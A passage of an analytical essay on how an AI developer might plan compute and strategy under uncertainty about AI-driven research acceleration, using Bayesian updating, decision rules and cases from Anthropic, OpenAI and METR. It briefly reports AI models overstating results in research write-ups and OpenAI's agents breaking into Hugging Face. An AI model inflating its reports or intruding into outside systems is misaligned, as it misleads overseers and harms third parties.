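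The two companies may be progressing differently, perhaps because Anthropic uses AI more effectively or started further behind. They may also be interpreting similar data in different ways. Google DeepMind attributed its above-trend model to a bigger effort, much as Ord explains Mythos. METR interpreted a run of high scores, including those of three unreleased models, as a new and steeper trend. A company with only one or two models above the earlier trend cannot easily tell which interpretation is right, and may need another year of models to find out.

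Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior Google DeepMind executive, then seemed to contradict the October finding. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports that he called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the company's recent gains. He used the term to mean AI that helps build its successors, which is closer to compounding gains than to AI that builds its successors without human direction.

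His remark is also compatible with a steady index. Suppose each step forward takes twice as much research as the last, and AI doubles the amount of research the company can do. Progress then continues at its old rate, but without AI that rate would have halved. METR had thought a marked acceleration at Anthropic would be surprising, partly because returns to research tend to diminish. So AI may be contributing even when a developer sees a straight line. The developer should ask what the line would have looked like without AI, which is much harder to measure.

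In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026), Epoch AI asked models to invent a training method as good as one that people had recently developed and the models had not seen. Despite thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Two newer models, which already knew of the method, did better but did not fully solve the task. The models' write-ups also overstated their results, so developers have reason to be cautious about relying on AI systems' reports of their own research.

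The results of the Epoch test and the METR study are compatible. METR studied a company whose researchers used AI, including models better than any on sale, while Epoch AI tested what models could invent by themselves. A tool that runs experiments quickly but produces few good ideas would double the pace of work at the company and fail Epoch's test. Together, the results fit the compounding gains scenario better than either of the others, though a result from models that a developer has already surpassed internally can go out of date within months.

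Progress can also double in speed without AI doing the research. Epoch AI's index of the best model from any developer began rising about 90% faster in April 2024, around the time developers turned to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and attributed it to those models, which came from a new technique that people had found. Nearly all of METR's baseline period falls after April 2024, so the acceleration at Anthropic comes on top of an already faster trend in the industry.

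### What forecasts add

A developer can also look at what forecasters expect. Sarma and colleagues reviewed the main forecasting methods and found that some of the inputs have predictive value, but that the methods for turning opinions into dates have serious weaknesses.

| Signal | How far to rely on it | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in compute | Fairly far | It follows from the economics of hardware |
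| Capital investment | Fairly far | Investors lose their own money if they are wrong |
| Scaling laws, which relate a model's performance to the resources used in training | Fairly far | The pattern has been regular so far |
| Prediction markets and forecasting sites | For short, precise questions | Few traders tie up money for decades, and the questions are narrow |
| Expert surveys | Little, for exact dates | Wording changes the answers, and nobody has a track record |
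| Public benchmarks | For a year or two | Models often reach the top score, or have seen the questions in training |

The more reliable signals mostly measure inputs to AI, such as compute and investment, which could keep growing for some time in all three scenarios. They help to show how long progress could continue, but not whether AI will take over the research. Investment is also partly circular as evidence, because when a developer orders chips in expectation of rapid progress, others use that order to predict rapid progress.

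The dates a developer might plan around depend heavily on definitions. Sarma and colleagues distinguish between when a capability first exists (probably inside the company that built it), when it is widely deployed, and when it measurably affects society. In American manufacturing, for example, the productivity gains from electricity came two to four decades after firms began to adopt it. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs before 2045 could therefore both be right.

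Forecasts vary considerably even when the definition is fixed. Rewording a question can shift the answer by ten to fifteen years. Between surveys of AI researchers in 2022 and 2023, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task moved from 2060 to 2047. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the median for AGI moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026, but the site has to use criteria that someone can check, and these set a lower bar than many definitions do.

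*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) uses a definition at the demanding end of the range. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel when AI would beat professionals at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming that it happens this century, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster 2047. Because the question covers every such occupation, a single one where AI falls short is enough to delay the date. The answers are also 21 to 24 years away, and Sarma and colleagues cite a study of past predictions, based on limited data, in which forecasters tended to put AGI 15 to 25 years ahead regardless of when they were asked.

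Experts can also underestimate how fast AI will progress on narrower questions. In a 2025 survey, a quarter of them gave an 81% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous mathematics problems, by 2040, while another quarter gave only 30%. AI solved one in September 2026. This is a single case, and mathematics suits AI unusually well because a computer can check a proof, but it should make a developer wary of relying on a distant median forecast.

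Forecasters who specialise in rapid progress have also had trouble telling which scenario is under way. The AI Futures Project lengthened its timelines in 2025 and shortened them again in early 2026. A developer that tied its budget to the group's median date would have rewritten the budget twice in less time than it takes to build a large data centre. By autumn 2026, METR's finding had put Anthropic's research speed-up some months ahead of *AI 2027*, in which AI does not double the pace of research until early 2027. Kwa's simpler version of the AI Futures Project's model, which METR's *Notes* lists under February 2026, put 99% automation of AI research at about 2032.

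People also responded differently to the METR study. Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. He said he had been seriously wrong and that the study made superintelligence within one or two years seem much more likely. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, changed his views only slightly, because he had already expected something of the kind. Neither response is unreasonable, because under Bayes' rule, how far someone should change their view depends on how surprising the evidence was to them.

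### How evidence changes the weights

To apply the rule, the developer multiplies its starting probability for each scenario by the chance of seeing the evidence if that scenario were true. It then divides each product by the sum of all the products, so that the new probabilities add up to one.

Suppose the developer measures a doubling in the pace of progress. It thinks this had a 0.2 chance of appearing if a stall is coming, 0.4 under compounding gains and 0.5 under self-improvement. These numbers are invented, like the starting probabilities. The chance under a stall is above zero because a new technique can double the pace for a year or two and then run out. The other two chances are higher and close together because both scenarios predict a speed-up.

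| | Stall | Compounding gains | Self-improvement | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting probability | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 1 |
| Chance of a measured doubling | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | – |
| Product | 0.04 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.39 |
| New probability | 0.10 | 0.51 | 0.38 | 1 |

The new probabilities add up to 0.99 because of rounding. The probability of a stall has halved. The probability of self-improvement has risen by only eight percentage points, despite such a striking finding, and that of compounding gains has barely changed. To tell self-improvement from compounding gains, the developer would need evidence about who chooses the research, such as a model that succeeds at Epoch AI's test.

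All this assumes that the measure is sound. Suppose there is a 50% chance that it is, and that an unsound measure would show a doubling 40% of the time in any scenario. The chance of seeing a doubling under a stall is then 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.4, or 0.3. The same calculation gives 0.4 for compounding gains and 0.45 for self-improvement. These probabilities are closer together than before, so the evidence changes the developer's estimates less, as the third row below shows.

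| What the developer concludes from | Stall | Compounding gains | Self-improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| No new evidence | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| A doubling, from a sound measure | 0.10 | 0.51 | 0.38 |
| A doubling, with an even chance that the measure is sound | 0.15 | 0.51 | 0.34 |
| A doubling, with a one-in-four chance that the measure is sound | 0.18 | 0.50 | 0.32 |
| A doubling, counted twice by mistake | 0.05 | 0.49 | 0.46 |
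| A sound doubling, and no speed-up at a second developer | 0.16 | 0.54 | 0.30 |

A planning team can easily count the same evidence twice. Anthropic's test scores, code counts and staff polls all come from one company and all rise when its models improve. News stories about the METR study add no evidence beyond the study itself. A team that treated two such reports as independent would raise its probability of self-improvement to 0.46 and nearly dismiss a stall, based on a single piece of evidence.

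The last row adds a finding like Google DeepMind's. Suppose another leading developer had a 0.6 chance of reporting no speed-up under a stall, 0.4 under compounding gains and 0.3 under self-improvement. A report of no speed-up would then bring the probability of self-improvement back to 0.30. A developer that heard about both companies would plan on noticeably different odds from one that heard only about Anthropic. If AI is contributing heavily to the second company's straight-line progress, even this correction is too strong.

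### Should a developer use probabilities at all?

Sarma and colleagues advise against debating precise probabilities and suggest that planners concentrate on scenarios that are plausible, consequential and hard to prepare for. A figure such as 0.38 also looks like a measurement, although it was calculated entirely from judgements. Someone at the company who wants more chips can choose judgements that justify buying them, and few people will ask where the figure came from once it is in a budget document.

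A developer that refuses to estimate the probability of each scenario still has to spend its money, and how it spends it implies some odds. Suppose a hedge costs $1 billion and would prevent a $5 billion loss if self-improvement arrived. On average, the hedge saves more than it costs only if the chance of self-improvement is above 0.2. A manager who won't name a probability and doesn't buy the hedge is acting as though the chance were lower than that. Colleagues would find that assumption easier to challenge if it were written down.

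This reply proves less than it seems to, because we can infer from a budget only that the company puts the chance below 0.2, and only if the company cares about average results. A developer that could not survive a $5 billion loss might sensibly buy the hedge even if it put the chance at 0.1, so its spending would reflect its need to avoid ruin as well as its estimate of the odds.

Ranges address most of both concerns. Suppose two managers both give compounding gains a probability of 0.5, but one starts with 0.2 for self-improvement and the other with 0.4, leaving the rest for a stall. Both accept the measured doubling as sound and agree on how likely it was under each scenario. After updating, they put self-improvement at 0.28 and 0.48, about as far apart as before. They can still agree to buy the $1 billion hedge, which pays on average when that probability is above 0.2. If the hedge cost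 $2 billion, it would pay on average only above 0.4, so their disagreement would affect the decision and be worth spending time on.

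## How should a developer choose its mainline plan?

A developer needs a decision rule as well as probabilities, because two managers who agree on every probability can still want different plans. One may look for the highest average return, while the other mainly wants to avoid a mistake that would end the company. Sarma and colleagues similarly argue that a government official and a venture capitalist who accept the same AGI forecast may act on it differently, because they weigh security risks against innovation differently.

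### Four plans and their payoffs

Suppose the developer has four plans to choose from. With small commitments, it rents chips on short contracts and signs up for little new capacity. In a mainline build, it orders the chips and hires the staff it would need under compounding gains. In a maximum build, it orders all the compute it can finance, expecting AI to take over the research soon. In a mainline build with hedges, it moves part of the mainline budget into hedges such as security work and contracts that are easier to leave.

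| Plan | Stall | Compounding gains | Self-improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small commitments | 80 | 40 | 10 |
| Mainline build | 50 | 90 | 30 |
| Maximum build | −100 | 60 | 100 |
| Mainline with hedges | 55 | 75 | 50 |

The payoffs are in invented points that stand for everything the developer cares about over the next few years, including profit and its position against rivals. The maximum build does badly in a stall because the developer must keep paying for chips it has little use for. The hedges lower the payoff by 15 points under compounding gains, but raise it by 5 in a stall and by 20 under self-improvement.

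### Planning for the likeliest scenario

The simplest rule is to choose the plan that does best in the most probable scenario. Courtney, Kirkland and Viguerie, in *Strategy Under Uncertainty*, describe this as the usual aim of corporate planning, and they think it works well in stable industries but can be dangerous elsewhere. They also noticed that when a company's budget process requires a single forecast, managers hide their doubts in the cash-flow figures to make a stronger case.

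Following the rule here, the developer chooses the mainline build, which earns 90 under compounding gains. But it would make the same choice whether it put the probability of compounding gains at 0.4 or 0.99, as long as no other scenario was more likely. It would also do so if the mainline build lost a thousand points in a stall, because the rule uses only the payoffs in the most likely scenario.

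*Assumption-Based Planning* (Dewar, Builder and colleagues, 1993), a RAND study for the US Army, argued that planning for one future was reasonable during the Cold War, when the world changed slowly, but not once the Soviet Union collapsed. Even a planner who picks the right scenario may get the details wrong. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Britain's risk register, which ranked an influenza pandemic highest from 2008 to 2020. A pandemic came, but the preparations had not allowed for people who spread the disease without symptoms.

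### Maximising expected value

The developer can use all three columns by multiplying each payoff by the probability of its scenario and adding the results, which gives the plan's expected value. At the starting probabilities, the expected value of the mainline build is 0.2 × 50 + 0.5 × 90 + 0.3 × 30 = 64. The idea comes from seventeenth-century work on gambling. In 1954 the American statistician Leonard Savage influentially defended a version of it by arguing that anyone whose choices are consistent in certain ways acts as though maximising the expected value of something.

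The table below also shows what happens after the developer measures a doubling in its pace of progress and updates its probabilities, and what happens if it mistakenly counts that doubling twice.

| Plan | Starting probabilities (0.20, 0.50, 0.30) | After a doubling (0.10, 0.51, 0.38) | Doubling counted twice (0.05, 0.49, 0.46) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small commitments | 39 | 32.6 | 28.2 |
| Mainline build | 64 | 62.8 | 60.4 |
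| Maximum build | 40 | 59.0 | 70.6 |
| Mainline with hedges | 63.5 | 63.3 | 62.5 |

The unhedged mainline leads by half a point at the starting probabilities, but the hedged plan leads by half a point after the doubling. A much smaller change would also reverse the order. If the chance of a stall stays at 0.2, the hedged plan takes the lead once the chance of self-improvement rises from 0.30 to just over 0.314. That is an increase of about 1.4 percentage points, and no one can estimate the future of AI to the nearest percentage point.

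The payoffs are no more certain. If the hedged plan earned 77 under compounding gains rather than 75, it would lead from the start, so a half-point lead is no reason to prefer either plan. The 24-point gap between these two plans and the others at the starting probabilities is more informative, though the maximum build closes most of that gap after a single piece of evidence.

A developer that counts the doubling twice would lower its probability of a stall to 0.05. The loss of 100 would then subtract only about five points from the maximum build's score, and the developer would pick that plan by a margin of eight points. An ordinary mistake in handling evidence can therefore lead a developer to choose the only one of these plans that could ruin it.

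If the probabilities of the other two scenarios stay in the same proportion, the hedged plan overtakes the unhedged one when the chance of a stall rises above about 0.27. Small commitments are the best choice only when it rises above about 0.6.

Courtney and colleagues think a company can calculate expected values when it faces a few distinct outcomes, such as a law passing or failing, but not when the outcome could fall anywhere along a range, because no list of scenarios would be complete. AI progress is closer to a range. For example, it could fall halfway between a stall and compounding gains, a case the table does not cover.

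The table also leaves out the effect of the developer's choice on the scenarios themselves. A large developer that chooses the maximum build may make self-improvement more likely or cause it to happen sooner, especially if its rivals respond in kind. The payoff of 100 depends on the developer staying in control of its systems. If a maximum build carried a 10% chance of a disaster worth −1,000 under self-improvement, the payoff in that column would fall from 100 to −10, a much larger change than any plausible revision of the probabilities would produce.

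### Minimising the largest regret

Savage proposed a different rule in 1951 for people who cannot or will not use probabilities. The rule is based on regret, which is the gap between what a plan yields in a scenario and what the best plan for that scenario would have yielded. The developer finds each plan's largest regret across the scenarios and chooses the plan for which it is smallest.

| Plan | Regret in a stall | Under compounding gains | Under self-improvement | Largest |
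|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small commitments | 0 | 50 | 90 | 90 |
| Mainline build | 30 | 0 | 70 | 70 |
| Maximum build | 180 | 30 | 0 | 180 |
| Mainline with hedges | 25 | 15 | 50 | 50 |

The hedged plan has the smaller largest regret, 50 against 70, and the comparison requires no estimate of how likely each scenario is. This makes the rule useful when a company's staff cannot agree on the odds, but the rule can also favor a plan with a much lower expected value. Suppose the hedges reduced the hedged plan's score under compounding gains by 40 points, to 50. Its expected value would drop to 51, against 64 for the unhedged mainline, but its largest regret would still be 50. A developer that looked only at regret would still choose the hedged plan and overlook the 40-point loss.

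Regret also depends on which plans are on the list. Someone might add a reckless plan that earns 150 under compounding gains and loses 300 in both other scenarios. Nobody would choose it, but it would raise the best result under compounding gains from 90 to 150. The hedged plan's largest regret would become 75 while the unhedged plan's stayed at 70, so the developer would switch to the unhedged plan. A manager could therefore steer the choice toward a favored plan by proposing another that no one intends to adopt.

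### Looking for a plan that does acceptably in many futures

In the early 2000s, the RAND researchers Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes developed an approach called robust decision making. Planners start with a candidate plan and use a computer to test it in hundreds or thousands of possible futures. They look for what the failures have in common, change the plan to address them and test it again. The goal is a plan that does acceptably in almost every future, even if some other plan would do better in any given one. Mengesha and colleagues contrast this with "predict-then-act", in which planners rank the dangers by likelihood and impact and then prepare for the highest-ranked ones.

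The developer can do a small version of this by hand. If it decides that it needs at least 40 points in every scenario, only the hedged plan qualifies. It can also compare the plans under many sets of probabilities, such as the 66 sets it gets by varying the three probabilities in steps of 0.1.

| Plan | Lowest payoff | Sets of probabilities (of 66) in which it comes within 10 points of the best plan |
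|---|---|---|
| Small commitments | 10 | 21 |
| Mainline build | 30 | 40 |
| Maximum build | −100 | 18 |
| Mainline with hedges | 50 | 46 |

The hedged plan falls more than 10 points short in 20 sets of probabilities, and in each of them the developer is fairly sure that some scenario will or won't happen. In six, the probability of a stall is at least 0.8, and in four, the probability of compounding gains is at least 0.8. In the other ten, the probability of a stall is at most 0.1 and that of self-improvement is at least 0.4. So hedging is a good choice unless the developer has good reason to be this confident. A full analysis would also vary the payoffs and factors the table leaves out, such as how fast customers pay.

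The weakness of this approach is that someone has to decide what counts as acceptable. With a floor of 30 points, the unhedged mainline passes too, and the developer must again compare 64 with 63.5. The result depends just as much on which futures are included. A set with many versions of a stall and few of self-improvement would favour caution even if no one had argued for it. Mengesha and colleagues note that 12 of the 15 scenarios American officials used for emergency planning involved terrorism, which skewed the resulting list of needs.

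A developer does not always have to decide which rule is right. Mengesha and colleagues rated what governments could do in AI emergencies, then ranked the options under five rules. Most of the rules gave nearly the same order, with general coordination near the top, although a rule that counted only decisive interventions put shutting down a deployed system first. Their test covered only 13 of 65 capabilities, but the method is easy to copy. Here, the hedged plan does better than the unhedged plan on regret and robustness, and equally well on expected value. The only rule that clearly favours the unhedged plan leaves out half the probability.

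A sensible procedure is to use expected value to discard plans that are far behind across the range of probabilities the managers hold, and then to choose among the rest by how badly each could turn out. If hedging lowered expected value by 13 points, as in the version above with the larger loss, the developer should want a strong reason to hedge, such as a threat to its survival, but it would hardly need one if the loss were half a point.

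### Finding the assumptions a plan depends on

After comparing whole plans and choosing one, a developer still has to find out which part of it is likely to fail. Assumption-based planning, which Dewar and colleagues developed for the Army, starts from an existing plan. The planners list what must be true for the plan to work and pick out the assumptions that events could overturn within the planning period. For each of those, they choose warning signs to watch, actions that might keep the assumption true, and actions that would reduce the harm if it failed.

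Dewar, in the later book *Assumption-Based Planning*, calls an assumption "load-bearing" if the plan's success depends heavily on it. The dangerous assumptions are both load-bearing and vulnerable, and planners often haven't noticed they are making them. In late 2000, Dewar's team told a manufacturing company's head of planning that the company's plans seemed to assume the economic boom would continue indefinitely. This surprised him, and the market turned before the company had finished thinking about it.

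Dewar explains the difference between influencing and hedging with an unreliable car. Taking it to a garage before an important dinner makes a breakdown less likely, while asking a neighbour to lend you another car prepares you for a breakdown. For the illustrative developer, part of the exercise might look like this:

| Assumption in the mainline build | Watch | Influence | Hedge |
|---|---|---|---|
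| Demand keeps growing fast enough to pay for new chips | Renewals and use by existing customers | Help customers fit AI into their work | Negotiate the right to sublet capacity |
| Larger models keep getting better | Results of medium-sized training runs | Fund research into new methods | Build products that sell well on present models |
| People still choose and check the research | Share of projects that AI proposes | Require human approval for large runs | Prepare stronger monitoring before it is needed |

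The developer cannot do all of this at once. Dewar and colleagues suggest asking how soon the assumption could fail, how much warning there would be, and how long the response would take. The developer can wait if the warning would leave enough time to respond; otherwise it should start now. It can usually wait to rent a few thousand more chips. But if a security team takes two years to build and AI might take over the research with six months' warning, the developer has to begin hiring 18 months before the warning comes.

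Dewar and colleagues illustrate the method with Shell, which was considering a multibillion-dollar gas platform in the North Atlantic. The platform would be profitable only if gas prices stayed high, and prices could fall if European governments dropped their informal limit on Soviet gas. Shell's planners therefore watched for Soviet politicians and economists who might open up the country, and had Mikhail Gorbachev on their list. Meanwhile, Shell worked to make the platform cheaper and avoided paying high prices for other companies' oil fields. When oil prices collapsed, it bought reserves at half what they had cost six months earlier. This success story comes from a book by an enthusiast for scenarios, so it illustrates the method but is weak evidence of how often it works.

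A hedge can also undermine the plan it protects. Dewar and colleagues compare this to facing a wild animal, when you should stand your ground because backing away to get a head start may provoke an attack. Similarly, a developer asking investors to pay for a data centre might alarm them by visibly preparing for AI progress to stall.

The method has a more serious difficulty in AI because it examines one broken assumption at a time, and a developer's assumptions tend to fail together. In a stall, larger models stop improving, rivals catch up, prices fall and investors leave, perhaps all within a year. Dewar and colleagues advise examining assumptions singly to keep the work manageable, since ten vulnerable assumptions can fail in 1,023 combinations, but they allow exceptions for combinations that clearly matter. A developer can use its scenarios to identify those combinations.

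### Spending that always pays, options and large bets

Courtney and colleagues sort a company's moves by how they pay off. No-regrets moves pay off in every scenario. Options cost a little and let the company expand later if things go well. Big bets bring large gains in some scenarios and large losses in others.

Software that serves customers with fewer chips is close to a no-regrets move. It protects profits in a stall and frees chips for research in the other two scenarios. Basic security is probably in the same category, since thieves would want the weights of a leading model in any scenario. Sarma and colleagues observe that preparing for harder contingencies often produces tools that also work in easier ones. A contract that reserves the right to more capacity next year is an option, and so is a small team working on an alternative to the Transformer. A data centre that takes three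 years to build and commits the developer for even longer is a big bet.

The same kind of purchase can belong to different groups. Courtney and colleagues note that even new capacity can be a no-regrets move if the company would need it in every scenario. The first 100 units of compute that a developer orders may be in use even after a stall, while the next 400 may be worth buying only if demand triples. The developer should therefore classify the parts of a compute order separately.

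Options limit losses, but they take resources and can weaken the plan. When Frederick Smith founded the delivery company FedEx, he could have leased aircraft and hired other firms to collect parcels. But standard-size leased planes would have brought him under restrictive federal rules, and outside couriers would have spoiled the door-to-door service he was selling. He bought his own fleet, came close to bankruptcy within two years and then transformed the industry. Smith's success doesn't show that he was right to take the risk, since we hear less about founders who made similar bets and failed.

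Microsoft left itself more ways to change course. In the mid-1990s it bet that people would do business online through a private network. When the open internet won, Microsoft rebuilt the service around it. Courtney and colleagues attribute this change to the company's willingness to cut its losses, its close watch on subscriber numbers and its engineers' general skills. An AI developer might take the last point seriously, because researchers who can move between training methods are also a hedge, even if the budget doesn't list them as one.

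Small investments can also make a developer feel more prepared than it is. Courtney and colleagues worry that companies that think they are reserving the right to play may only be reserving "the right to lose". A three-person team studying a new kind of model is an option only if the developer could give it enough chips and staff to matter once the idea worked.

### OpenAI's goal for March 2028

OpenAI has published a research goal with dates, which is unusual. The Decoder reported in October 2025 that the company aimed to have an AI "research intern" by September 2026 and a fully autonomous AI researcher that could run its own projects by March 2028. Sam Altman, its chief executive, said at the time that the company might fail completely at this.

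OpenAI has kept its target date of March 2028 but softened the goal. In June, Altman and Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, wrote in *Built for broad benefit* (2026) that by then AI systems "may" be doing a significant fraction of OpenAI's research alongside its own researchers. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, describes an automated researcher working under human supervision. The goal of October 2025 comes close to the self-improvement scenario, while the later versions describe compounding gains. A developer that changed its goal in this way would be planning for a different future, even if it kept the same date and ordered the same chips.

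OpenAI announced in September that, by its own measurements, it had met its target of building a research intern, a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI's November update, also titled *Research acceleration* (2026), estimated that agents completed 35% of tasks of four to eight hours on their own in October, up from 13% in March. They succeeded at 79% of jobs monitoring training runs but only 25% of jobs writing code to serve models. The two announcements can both be true because an intern can have help. More than half of the successful longer tasks in the six months before the September report had needed at least one human intervention. But the announcements show that a company has a lot of discretion in deciding whether it has met its own target.

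Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación* (2026) adds two details from the November report that bear on the harder goal. OpenAI warned that some of the improvement may come from changes in which tasks researchers hand over. The researchers who worked on the first stage of training for GPT-6 Astra, released in September, also credited people with all of its central ideas, while for GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, some said they had developed ideas in conversation with the company's coding agent. The change is progress toward the 2028 goal, though from a very low starting point.

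A dated goal helps a large organisation coordinate, and outsiders can check whether it has been met. It becomes dangerous if everything depends on meeting it, but Altman and Pachocki list two other main goals for OpenAI, speeding up the economy and giving everyone a personal AGI. OpenAI could make some progress on both even if its models never ran a research project, so its products partly hedge against a stall in AI progress.

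OpenAI has also shown that it can interrupt the plan. After its agents broke into the company Hugging Face in July, it paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks. In August it restricted work on Astra further. Within a week, researchers were using another 59% less computing capacity for Astra-class models in the affected kinds of training, but more work on other models made up for about 85% of the drop. So chips ordered for one line of research were still mostly used when that line slowed down. OpenAI also moved staff between areas. It recorded 77% more working weeks on safety and alignment in September than in January, from new hires and from researchers who switched to that work.

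The least hedged part of OpenAI's plan is the link between its goal and safety. OpenAI says it does not yet know how to get safely all the way to recursive self-improvement, and Altman and Pachocki expect to need help from AI systems to make enough progress on alignment. If AI turns out to be bad at research, OpenAI loses that help but also has less need of it. But the help is a poor hedge against AI becoming good at research before anyone can trust it, because it would be unreliable when the company most depended on it.

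OpenAI's other protection is a promise to slow down or stop. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, sees a tension here. Pachocki wrote that no laboratory could responsibly keep scaling at full speed for much longer, but also that the best argument for training smarter models quickly was the need to build defences. Both claims could be right, but they lead to opposite decisions in an emergency. The June and September statements do not explain which claim would take priority, or what would replace the 2028 goal if OpenAI missed it.

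### What if self-improvement comes in 2027, and what if it doesn't?

Zvi Mowshowitz considers any plan bad if it assumes there is more time than 2027 allows, or if it assumes the crucial events happen in 2027 and has no fallback if they take longer. He puts the chance of AI that can fully automate AI research in 2027 at under 50%, but not far under. If nobody deliberately slows down, he would be surprised not to see something close to such AI by the end of 2028.

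The AI Futures Project's forecasters shortened their timelines even more. After METR's study of Anthropic, they all came to think that AI able to take over AI research would probably arrive during 2027, assuming no deliberate slowdown. Eli Lifland's median had been about 2030. Mowshowitz thinks some people are now overreacting and treating 2027 as the baseline. A company that did so would be repeating the error of planning for the most likely scenario, this time one with faster progress.

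In the table, small commitments fail the first half of the test because they earn only 10 points under self-improvement. The maximum build fails the second half badly because it loses 100 points in a stall. It still looks like the natural plan for someone with short timelines, because if the chance of a stall is 0.1, it has the highest expected value once the chance of self-improvement passes about 0.45, which is not far from Mowshowitz's odds.

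It may fail the first half too. If a developer signed a large compute contract in December 2026 with a lead time of 12 to 18 months, the first chips would arrive between December 2027 and June 2028. If self-improvement came in 2027, the developer would have to rely on the chips, staff and security it already had or could obtain quickly. The payoff of 100 therefore assumes that self-improvement doesn't come until the data centres open. A developer that takes 2027 seriously should put its effort into what it can change within months, such as who has access to the weights, how closely people monitor AI agents and how it would halt a training run.

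On paper, the hedged plan passes both halves of the test, with 50 points under self-improvement and at least 55 otherwise. That would not reassure Mowshowitz, who says he has seen no plan that would make superintelligence likely to go well if someone built it in 2027. A company can also survive financially in a scenario that goes badly for everyone else. For that case, the ability to stop may be the most important hedge.

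OpenAI's plan does fairly well on the second half of the test, because the company sells products that people want whether or not AI can do research by March 2028. On the first half, OpenAI has promised to stop and has paused once, which is evidence that it might. But that pause followed an attack, and AI that was taking over research might give no such obvious signal. Safety work timed to be ready for March 2028 would also come too late if AI took over research before then.

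To pass the second half, a developer also needs enough money to wait. Even with popular products and a sound fallback, it could fail if it had promised to pay for more computing capacity than those products could support.

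## How much computing capacity should a developer commit to years ahead?

A developer is most likely to make that mistake with its compute contracts. Dario Amodei has explained in unusual detail how Anthropic weighs the risk of ordering too much compute against the risk of ordering too little.

### Why Amodei would not order for another tenfold year

In the February 2026 interview *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, Dwarkesh Patel asked Amodei why Anthropic was not buying far more compute, given that Amodei expected a "country of geniuses" in a data centre within about one to three years.

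Because of the lead time, Amodei had to choose early in 2026 how much compute Anthropic would have in 2027. Anthropic's revenue had grown about tenfold a year, from almost nothing to $100 million in 2023, $1 billion in 2024 and $9 billion or $10 billion in 2025. At that rate, it would reach $100 billion at the end of 2026 and $1 trillion at the end of 2027. A developer that trusted the trend could order $1 trillion of compute a year to match, committing itself to pay $5 trillion over five years.

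If revenue grew fivefold a year instead, it would reach $250 billion by the end of 2027, a quarter of the yearly bill. If the growth came a year late, revenue would reach only $100 billion. Amodei said that no hedge could save a company in that position.

He also said that revenue of $800 billion would be too little, but that is true only if the developer spends all its expected revenue on compute. In a simplified model he gave later in the interview, $100 billion of compute supports $150 billion of revenue. A developer expecting $1 trillion in revenue would then need about $670 billion of compute, which $800 billion in revenue would cover. The other two cases would ruin the company under either assumption.

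Anthropic therefore bought enough computing capacity for revenue in the hundreds of billions of dollars, not trillions. Amodei accepted some risk of turning customers away and some risk of buying too much. He expected business customers to be less fickle than consumers, and good profit margins to absorb moderate errors.

Patel thought this caution did not fit well with Amodei's forecast. He argued that a developer with a country of geniuses would not have to wait for a bank or a drug company to hire them, because the geniuses could start their own companies or work on better AI. He also argued that if a rival was buying $1 trillion of compute a year, a developer with $300 billion would fall behind.

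Amodei replied that AI takes time to spread through the economy, so trillions in revenue could follow the models by one year, two, or conceivably five. He said the rival with $1 trillion of compute might go bankrupt before it gained anything, and that the world could not make $10 trillion worth of chips by mid-2027 anyway. He added that the industry was roughly tripling what it built each year, which would bring its spending to trillions of dollars a year by 2028 or 2029.

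Patel found the conclusion sensible but was not fully persuaded. He said it would suit someone who thought trillions in revenue were ten years away. Amodei rejected that view and said he found it hard to imagine the industry not reaching trillions before 2030. A cautious order is weak evidence of what a developer believes. Even a developer that was 80% sure of the date would run a one-in-five risk of bankruptcy if it placed an order it could pay for only if it was right.

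### How many chips to order when demand is uncertain

Economists call this the newsvendor problem, after a seller who must buy the day's newspapers before knowing how many people will want one. Let *Cu* be the profit the seller loses for each unit it is short, and *Co* the cost of each unit left over. Let *F(Q)* be the probability that demand is no higher than *Q*, the amount ordered. One more unit earns *Cu* if demand exceeds *Q* and wastes *Co* if it does not, so it is worth buying as long as

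(1 − *F(Q)*) × *Cu* > *F(Q)* × *Co*

The two sides are equal when *F(Q)* = *Cu*/(*Cu* + *Co*), and the seller should order up to that percentile of demand.

In Amodei's simplified model, each dollar spent on capacity for customers supports $3 of revenue. A developer that is short by a dollar's worth of capacity loses $3 of revenue but saves the dollar, so *Cu* is 2. A dollar's worth of idle capacity wastes $1, so *Co* is 1 and the ratio *Cu*/(*Cu* + *Co*) is 2/3. An extra unit of capacity is therefore worth ordering if the chance of needing it is above one in three.

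Suppose a developer has revenue of $10 billion, and demand will grow twofold (with probability 0.2), fivefold (0.5) or tenfold (0.3) by the time new chips arrive. The developer can consider its chip order in three parts.

| Capacity to serve | Cost | Chance of needing it | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| The first $20 billion of revenue | $6.7 billion | 1.0 | +$13.3 billion |
| The next $30 billion | $10.0 billion | 0.8 | +$14.0 billion |
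| The next $50 billion | $16.7 billion | 0.3 | −$1.7 billion |

The developer should order for fivefold growth. The last piece narrowly fails the test, and would pass if the chance of tenfold growth rose from 0.3 to a little over a third. These probabilities match the ones for stall, compounding gains and self-improvement, but a developer should not assume that the two sets are always equal. For example, self-improvement could come with slow diffusion and only twofold growth. If that accounted for half of the chance of self-improvement, the chance of tenfold growth would be 0.15, and ordering the last piece would clearly be a mistake.

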